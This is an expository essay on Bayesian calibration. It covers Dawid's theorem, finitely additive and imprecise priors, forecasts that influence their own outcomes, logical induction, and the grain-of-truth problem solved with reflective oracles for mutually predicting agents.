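In *An Axiomatic Theory of Inductive Inference* (2018), Luciano Pomatto and Alvaro Sandroni characterized disbelief in induction by axioms on subjective probabilities. According to Nielsen and Stewart, Pomatto and Sandroni thought that the charge of arrogance also applies to finitely additive agents, because some of these agents are certain that they will solve a hard inference problem. Nielsen and Stewart answer that other finitely additive agents are not certain of this, which is enough if modesty only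 has to be permissible. That answers the argument as stated, but not the objection that the permitted doubt is useless.

### Certain of being miscalibrated

Dawid thought that dropping countable additivity would not change his conclusion about calibration, and the prior with the changing coins fits his view. Its forecasts match those of an ordinary agent that gives equal weight to a 10% coin and a 90% coin. If the frequency of rain settles at 90%, the forecasts approach 90%, even as the agent becomes certain that the long-run frequency will be 10%. The agent expects to be misled about the long run but still expects its daily forecasts to be calibrated, so examples like Elga's don't automatically carry over to calibration.

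A simpler example does refute Dawid's claim about the theorem. Let a fair coin decide the weather on the first $m$ days, let it rain on every later day, and again take a generalized limit as $m$ grows. Every record of $n$ days has probability $2^{-n}$, so the agent always forecasts 50%. But the agent is certain that it will rain every day from some day on, in which case its gap tends to −0.5. So the agent is certain that it will be miscalibrated, even though it is coherent in the finite sense.

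Nielsen and Stewart's second result generalizes this point. Every forecasting system fails the high-low test on typical sequences, so for every system there is a finitely additive prior that yields the same forecasts and assigns probability one to failure. If the system gives every record positive probability, mixing this prior with the countably additive one produces an agent that assigns its own failure a probability of 30%, or any other value. Two agents can therefore make the same forecasts and accept the same bets on finite records, while one is certain that it will be calibrated and the other is certain that it won't.

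But the objection by Gong and colleagues also applies here. No record would change the 30%, and the 30% would never affect a forecast. An agent that learned it had been badly miscalibrated for a million days would be no more worried about its calibration in the limit than before.

Countable additivity enters Dawid's proof only in the step from finite periods to all time. For any coherent agent, a standard inequality for martingales implies that, over all days, the probability of a gap of 0.25 or more at any time from day 1,000 to a later day $M$ is at most

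$$\frac{1}{2\times1000\times0.25^2}=0.008,$$

however large $M$ is. Finite additivity is enough here, because there are only finitely many records of $M$ days. With countable additivity, the same bound holds for all time after day 1,000. Without it, the agent in the last example can give a probability of at most 0.008 to such a gap in the next trillion years, and still be certain that one will come.

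Dawid was wrong about his theorem but right about the practical puzzle that troubled him. Every coherent agent must assign a low probability to a large gap between its forecasts and the observed frequencies in a finite record, whether or not it accepts countable additivity.

Giving up countable additivity also has a drawback. The agent that expects endless rain gives probability zero to day 1 being the last dry day, to day 2 being the last dry day, and so on. For each day, it would therefore consider it fair to promise, for nothing, to pay $100 if that day is the last dry one. But the agent is certain that there will be a last dry day, so if it made all these promises, it would be certain to lose $100. Nielsen and Stewart mention arguments of this kind, which use infinitely many bets, as one defence of countable additivity, though philosophers dispute them.

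### Sets of priors

Brian Weatherson replies in a 2015 paper, *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*, that a Bayesian agent can be rationally modest about its own success only if its probabilities are imprecise. Such an agent has a set of priors rather than one, and conditionalizes each on what it observes. Every prior in the set can be countably additive and assign probability 1 to its own success, but the agent as a whole need not be certain of success, since one prior may give a high probability to another's failure.

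Suppose the set contains two priors, one on which it rains each day independently with probability 1/3 and another on which that probability is 2/3, and the agent announces 1/3 every day. The first prior gives probability one to the agent's being calibrated, and the second gives it zero. The second also gives probability close to one to a gap of more than 0.25 between the announced probability and the frequency of rain over the first thousand odd-numbered days. The agent is therefore no longer committed to odds of 250 to 1 against such a gap. Imprecision is the only one of these replies that lets the agent doubt its success over a finite record.

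An agent that is unsure which of two priors to trust also has difficulty choosing a forecast. Suppose that under one prior the frequency of rain is certain to be 1/3, and under the other it is certain to be 2/3. If the agent compromises on 50%, its forecast is off by 1/6 under either prior, so it knows that it will be miscalibrated. If it instead gives the whole range from 1/3 to 2/3, there is no single forecast to compare with the frequency of rain, and the tests in this debate don't apply.

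Conditionalization doesn't narrow the range either. After a thousand days on which it rained 667 times, the set still contains both priors, because each gives its own coin probability one. The agent could discard the first prior for its bad record, but that would mean applying the kind of test Dawid wanted, and conditionalization has no rule for when to apply it.

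## What changes when forecasts refer to or influence themselves

Conditionalization includes no step in which an agent tests its own prior. One explanation is that, in the classical model, the agent's picture of the world doesn't include the agent itself. In the debate over radical probabilism, a sceptic suggested that Bayesians only lack calibration as an explicit part of their model, and are not actually uncalibrated. The defender answered that this depends on the prior, and that the classical theory gives no instructions for constructing a calibrated one.

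The defender is right that coherence doesn't favour calibrated priors over others. But the prior derived from Foster and Hart's deterministic forecaster passes every smooth test without an explicit model of the agent, so such a model isn't necessary.

"Self-reference" can mean that an agent has opinions about its own forecasts, that its forecasts influence the events they are about, or that others are predicting the agent. These situations affect calibration differently.

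### Opinions about one's own forecasts

A classical agent assigns probabilities to its own future forecasts. In Dawid's model, tomorrow's forecast depends only on what the agent will know by then, so the agent can assign a probability to "tomorrow's forecast will be above 60%" just as it does to rain. Before day 1, the counting agent knows that its forecast for day 2 will be 2/3 if day 1 is wet and 1/3 if it is dry, and it gives each possibility probability 1/2. "My forecasts will be calibrated" is a more complicated event of the same type, and the agent gives it probability one.

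The agent also trusts its later forecasts completely. Its present probability of rain on day 10, conditional on its later forecasting a 70% chance, is 70%. Philosophers call this the reflection principle. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson, 2025) uses it to motivate one account of calibration, which requires outcomes to match a forecast value on the occasions when someone announces that value. The paper calls this "self-realization", but the term does not mean that forecasts cause their own success.

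The agent has no doubts about its prior or its arithmetic. Suppose a fault makes its display show 80% whenever the correct result is 90%. If its prior covers displays as well as weather, the agent can learn about the fault by conditionalization, and will then believe 90% when it sees "80%". But it trusts the calculation that produced this new belief. It could add hypotheses about faults in that calculation, but this would require a third calculation. Wherever it stops, Dawid's theorem applies to the final forecasts, and the agent is certain that they will be calibrated.

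Dawid thought that a self-calibrating prior would have to use its calibration record so far when forecasting the next day. A forecasting system can easily do this, but Oakes showed that no such system is calibrated on every sequence under sharp tests.

### Outcomes that depend on the forecast

Rain doesn't respond to forecasts, but traffic and bank runs do. To keep the same notation, imagine weather that responds too, so that the chance of rain is

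$$g(p)=0.2+0.5p$$

when the forecast is $p$. A forecast of 30% makes the chance 35%. If the forecaster changes the forecast to 35%, the chance becomes 37.5%, and further corrections bring both numbers closer to 40%. A forecast of 40% makes itself correct, since $0.2+0.5\times0.4=0.4$. It is the only fixed point of $g$.

The counting agent finds this forecast without knowing that it has any influence. If its forecast after $n$ days is $f$ and the next day's weather is $a$, its new forecast is $f+(a-f)/(n+3)$. The expected change is therefore

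$$\frac{g(f)-f}{n+3}=-\frac{f-0.4}{2(n+3)},$$

which always points towards 40%. The agent starts at 50%, and its expected forecast is 44.3% after 10 days, 41.5% after 100 and 40.5% after 1,000. Random fluctuations also die out, because each day's weather moves the forecast less than the last. The forecast and the true chance almost surely both converge to 40% under this process, so the agent passes every test based on a fixed selection rule. Yet its prior treats the days as independent tosses of a coin that no forecast can affect.

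Some rules have several fixed points. Suppose drivers respond to forecasts of a petrol shortage by filling their tanks, so that a forecast of $p$ makes the chance of a shortage $3p^2-2p^3$. A forecast of 30% then produces a chance of 21.6%, and a forecast of 70% produces 78.4%. The fixed points are 0%, 50% and 100%. The counting agent starts at 50%, but the first day's outcome moves its forecast away, and the forecast then tends to drift towards the nearer extreme. It almost surely approaches either 0% or 100%, with equal probability. Drivers would much prefer 0%, but the agent is calibrated in both cases, so calibration doesn't determine which self-fulfilling forecast a forecaster should make.

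Dawid's spoiling rule has no fixed point, because the chance of rain drops from 100% to 0% at a forecast of 50%. A continuous rule always has one, but a forecaster may still struggle to get close enough to it. Suppose the chance of rain is 100% for forecasts up to 49%, 0% for forecasts of 51% or more, and falls linearly in between. The fixed point is 50%, but a forecast of 49.5% makes the chance of rain 75%.

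The counting agent converges even here. After 10,000 days its forecast is typically within about 0.05 percentage points of 50%, which keeps the true chance within about 2.5 points of 50%. If the chance falls over an interval a hundred times narrower, the agent needs about a million days to bring the true chance that close to 50%.

### Hypotheses about one's own errors

An agent can include a forecast-dependent hypothesis in its prior. Suppose it gives probability $w$ to the rule $0.2+0.5p$, where $p$ is its own forecast, and probability $1-w$ to a coin with a 70% chance of rain. Its forecast has to be the weighted average of what the two hypotheses imply:

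$$p=w(0.2+0.5p)+(1-w)\,0.7 .$$

For $w=1/2$ the solution is 60%. At that forecast, the hypotheses imply chances of 50% and 70%, which average to 60%. The agent solves an equation like this every day and conditionalizes as usual. The solutions define an ordinary forecasting system, so the agent has an ordinary coherent prior. If the forecast-dependent hypothesis is true, the prior contains the truth, and the forecasts almost surely converge to 40%.

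The same method shows why an agent can't hold the suspicion that its forecasts will always be too low. Let the first hypothesis now be that the chance of rain is always ten points above the agent's forecast. The equation becomes $p=w(p+0.1)+(1-w)\,0.7$, with solution

$$p=0.7+0.1\,\frac{w}{1-w}.$$

With $w=0.1$, the agent forecasts a 71.1% chance of rain, and its suspicion implies 81.1%. This is consistent, but each wet day supports the suspicion and raises $w$. When $w$ reaches 2/3, the forecast is 90% and the suspicion implies certain rain. If $w$ rises further, the suspicion implies a chance above 100%. Starting from $w=0.1$, this happens after sixteen wet days in a row.

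We could repair the hypothesis by capping the chance at 100%, but then the forecast approaches 100% as $w$ approaches one, and the ten-point error disappears. The agent can describe a permanent ten-point error, but the description cannot hold once the evidence for it is strong enough.

### A price for a sentence about that price

Logical induction has to deal with self-reference directly. A program calculates the market's prices, so statements about those prices are mathematical statements, which the market also prices. *Logical Induction* proves that the market's probabilities for statements about its own current prices become accurate, up to a small margin of error. For example, suppose a program can efficiently write out a list of sentences, one for each day. On late enough days, if the price of that day's sentence is well inside the range from 60 to 70 cents, the market gives a probability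 near one, that same day, to the statement that the price is in that range.

The difficult case is a sentence that is true if and only if its own price on day $n$ is below 80 cents. Logicians know how to construct such sentences. A share is worth $1 if the price is below 80 cents, because the sentence is then true, and nothing otherwise. No price is therefore correct, just as no forecast is correct under Dawid's rule.

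*Logical Induction* proves that, for a list of sentences, one for each day, each saying that its own price that day will be below 80 cents, the prices converge to 80 cents. If they stayed near 75, a trader could make unlimited profit by buying, and if they stayed near 85, another could do so by selling. But no permitted trader can buy at 79.999 cents and sell at 80, because orders must vary continuously with prices. The paper compares the market to a person whose friend has a precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely it is that a scan tomorrow morning will show the person has less than 80% confidence in this claim. As the scan approaches, the person's confidence should settle so close to 80% that they can't tell what the scan will show.

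On tests that allow enough time for feedback, the market's gap tends to zero. About 80% of the tested sentences must therefore be true, so the price is very slightly below 80 cents in about 80% of cases. A critic who uses a sharp threshold at 80 cents would still find that every sentence priced below 80 cents is true and every other one is false. Like the prior derived from Foster and Hart's forecaster, the market passes smooth tests but fails sharp ones.

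### Two players who predict each other

An agent's forecasts can also influence the world through other agents who are trying to predict that agent. Suppose two people play rock-paper-scissors repeatedly, and each uses a version of the counting agent's prior. Each believes the other picks moves independently with fixed probabilities, estimates those probabilities from the other's past moves, and plays the move with the highest expected score. When moves look equally good, both prefer rock to paper and paper to scissors.

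Both players then make the same moves. They play rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times, with each run two rounds longer than the last. After 10,000 rounds, each player has changed moves only 99 times, but each still puts the chance that the other will repeat the previous move at about one in three. Someone who always played the move that beats the previous one would win about 99% of the rounds. The players' forecasts are badly miscalibrated on the rounds that follow a rock, because another rock nearly always comes next.

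Each player wrongly assumes that the other uses a simpler method than their own. They could add the hypothesis that the other tends to repeat the previous move, but then both would start to play the move that beats the previous one. They would go from rock to paper to scissors in successive rounds instead of repeating moves.

Two players could try to predict each other by simulation. As *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes, the first player's program then runs the second player's program, which runs the first player's, and so on without end, so neither ever makes a move. Solomonoff's universal prior covers every computable opponent, but a player who uses it to choose the best moves is not computable. If two such players meet, neither player's prior covers the other.

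Some small classes of strategies avoid the problem. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this game, a player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player considers only strategies that cooperate until some fixed round or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. The best reply to any beliefs about these strategies is another strategy of the same type, so each player's prior can contain the other's actual strategy. If we add the strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, the best reply is no longer in the class.

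The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best replies to beliefs about that class. It matters because Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that, in an infinitely repeated game, players whose priors contain a grain of truth eventually play approximately a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

### Why the problem is hard

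Nachbar (2005), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, proved that three reasonable conditions conflict in a large class of repeated games. The first is that the players learn to forecast the game whenever each plays a strategy the other anticipates. The second is that the sets of anticipated strategies are rich. The third is that each player anticipates at least one of the other's best replies. If the first two hold, neither player anticipates any of the other's best replies.

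The reason is similar to Putnam's diagonal argument. Suppose player 2 anticipates that player 1 might use a strategy $S$. If beliefs are rich, player 1 anticipates that player 2 might use a strategy that regularly beats $S$. While losing to that strategy, player 1 would learn to predict its next move, and would have no reason to continue with $S$ after seeing that it was about to lose. So $S$ was not a best reply to player 1's beliefs.

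Norman (2022) argues that the first condition is stronger than necessary. For play to converge to an equilibrium, players only have to learn to predict optimal play, not every strategy they can imagine. This is possible in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games, in which players gain by making matching choices. The approach is less promising for rock-paper-scissors, where each player gains by being unpredictable.

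Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, argue that in some games with uncertain payoffs, perfectly rational players cannot learn to predict each other. In matching pennies, for example, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Suppose each payoff is changed by a small random amount drawn from a continuous distribution. A perfectly rational player will randomize only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected value, which now has probability zero, so neither player randomizes. But then an opponent who learned to predict a player's moves would exploit them, and the player would have to change them.

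An accurate prediction therefore leads to behaviour that makes it inaccurate. Foster and Young show that the predicted probability of some action differs substantially from the true probability in a positive fraction of rounds. Kalai, Lehrer and Smorodinsky proved an equivalence which implies that forecasts with such lasting errors must fail some calibration test.

This result depends on perfect optimization. A perfectly rational player switches from heads to tails as soon as tails looks slightly better, which is as abrupt as Dawid's spoiling rule. Players whose choices change gradually with expected payoffs can, with suitable priors, learn to play approximately an equilibrium. As before, continuity helps because it ensures that some pair of forecasts will be correct when the players act on them.

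### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues solved the grain of truth problem by letting the agents consult a reflective oracle. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program could answer. A reflective oracle takes a number $p$, an input and a program that may toss coins, and reports whether the program's probability of printing 1 on that input is greater than $p$. The program may also consult the oracle, so the oracle's answers must be consistent with the behaviour they help produce.

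The oracle must answer "yes" if the probability is above $p$ and "no" if it is below. If the probability is exactly $p$, it may answer at random. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether its own probability of printing 1 is greater than 1/2, then prints 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if the answer is "no". Always answering "yes" would be wrong, because the program would then never print 1, and always answering "no" would be wrong because it would then always print 1. The only consistent solution is to answer "yes" half the time, which makes the program's probability of printing 1 exactly 1/2. If the threshold in the query were 30% instead, the oracle would have to answer "no" 30% of the time.

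Dawid's rule has no such solution because the weather responds to the exact number the forecaster announces. A program that consults the oracle gets only a random answer, so it can't reliably do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. As with Foster and Vohra's random forecasts, the randomness must be something the adversary can't predict or control.

The class now contains every strategy that a program with access to the oracle can carry out. Such a program can find another program's probabilities by asking the oracle to compare them with 1/2, then with 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. If the other program sometimes runs forever without printing anything, the oracle divides up the missing probability. An agent can therefore average over all the strategies in the class and find a best reply using only the oracle. This makes its own strategy part of the class, so another agent's prior can give it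 positive weight. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* states that a Bayesian agent of this type has a grain of truth even if its environment contains equally powerful agents of the same type.

This restores the earlier calibration guarantee. The true process, including the other agents, is among the agent's hypotheses, so the agent's forecasts of what it will observe are almost surely calibrated under that process. The agent may still act badly. Leike and colleagues point out that an agent may avoid an action because it wrongly expects a disaster, and so never discover its mistake. Their convergence result is for agents that explore by Thompson sampling, which means picking a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acting for a while as if it were true.

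The 2016 paper had not fully stated or proved a solution to the problem as Kalai and Lehrer posed it, for ordinary Bayesian players in a known repeated game. Wyeth and colleagues filled this gap by proving that such players, if they share a reflective oracle, come to play approximately like a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care almost entirely about the current round end up choosing heads and tails about equally often.

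They also explain why this does not contradict the negative results. One version of Nachbar's theorem assumes that for every random strategy in the class, some deterministic strategy in the class always picks moves that the random one plays with substantial probability. This assumption fails because the oracle's answers are random. Foster and Young's argument requires payoffs that vary by arbitrary real numbers, but the class of programs is countable, so it excludes most such payoffs. The oracle can also adjust the players' beliefs so that heads and tails have exactly equal value.

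The solution relies on a reflective oracle, whose answers no program can calculate. Leike and colleagues proved that a program can produce guesses that converge to the answers of some reflective oracles, but nobody can tell how close the guesses are at any stage. An agent that relied on a computable approximation would still be vulnerable to an opponent who ran the same program and did the opposite of what it predicted. The solution also requires all the players to use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see what would justify this assumption, although they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture.

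*fixed points in mortal population games* mentions another possible solution, infra-Bayesianism, in which an agent's hypotheses may describe only part of its environment. The agent could then learn a regularity in its opponent's play without a hypothesis that specifies every move. This weakens the grain-of-truth requirement, but such an agent doesn't always have a single probability to test for calibration.

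### Agents that predict themselves

In all these models the agent is uncertain about others but knows its own strategy. Recent work drops this assumption too. Wyeth and colleagues study Self-AIXI, an agent with one prior over its environment and another over its own behaviour. It chooses the action that looks best given its predictions of what it will do later, instead of planning its whole future. The original 2023 proposal assumed that the agent's actual strategy was among those it considered possible, but didn't give a class of strategies for which this was true. Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct such a class.

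*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines the two priors into one. Its agents have hypotheses about entire universes, including themselves, and predict their own actions and observations. An agent's choice can then be evidence about what similar agents will do.

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets nothing. If an agent thinks there is a 90% chance that the other player will make the same choice it does, it expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 from defecting, so it cooperates. An agent that treated the other player's choice as independent of its own would defect.

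Meulemans and colleagues show that the predictions of such agents converge to the truth if their prior contains the true universe, and they again use reflective oracles to ensure that it does. An agent that predicts itself therefore still needs a grain of truth, and this condition is more demanding because the prior must also cover the agent.

Calibration also provides little evidence about the beliefs that led the agent to cooperate. If the agent cooperates in every round, its record can show whether the other player cooperates 90% of the time, but not whether the other player would have defected if the agent had. Meulemans and colleagues allow for this by defining a subjective equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy is the best one according to its own beliefs. Their agents are sure to reach approximately such an equilibrium, even though some of those beliefs may never be tested.

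### Whether self-reference explains miscalibration

Miscalibration doesn't require self-reference. The counting agent is miscalibrated in strictly alternating weather, which doesn't depend on forecasts, and the agent with two wrong coins is miscalibrated when a fair coin decides the outcome. Self-reference also doesn't always cause miscalibration, since the counting agent becomes calibrated when a forecast of $p$ makes the chance of rain $0.2+0.5p$.

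An agent can be calibrated without an explicit model of its own calibration. Adding one may not help, since Nielsen and Stewart's finitely additive agents can doubt their own calibration without changing any of their forecasts. An agent's opinions about itself explain why it is so confident, but not its errors.

Forecasts that influence events make errors unavoidable only when events respond so abruptly that no forecast would be correct. Weather doesn't respond this way, but an opponent in rock-paper-scissors might. Mutual prediction is therefore the best reason to connect self-reference with miscalibration. When agents reason about one another, each one's strategy depends on its beliefs about the others, and an ordinary prior will probably leave that strategy out. The errors have the same cause as those of the agent with two wrong coins, whose prior gives no weight to what is actually happening.
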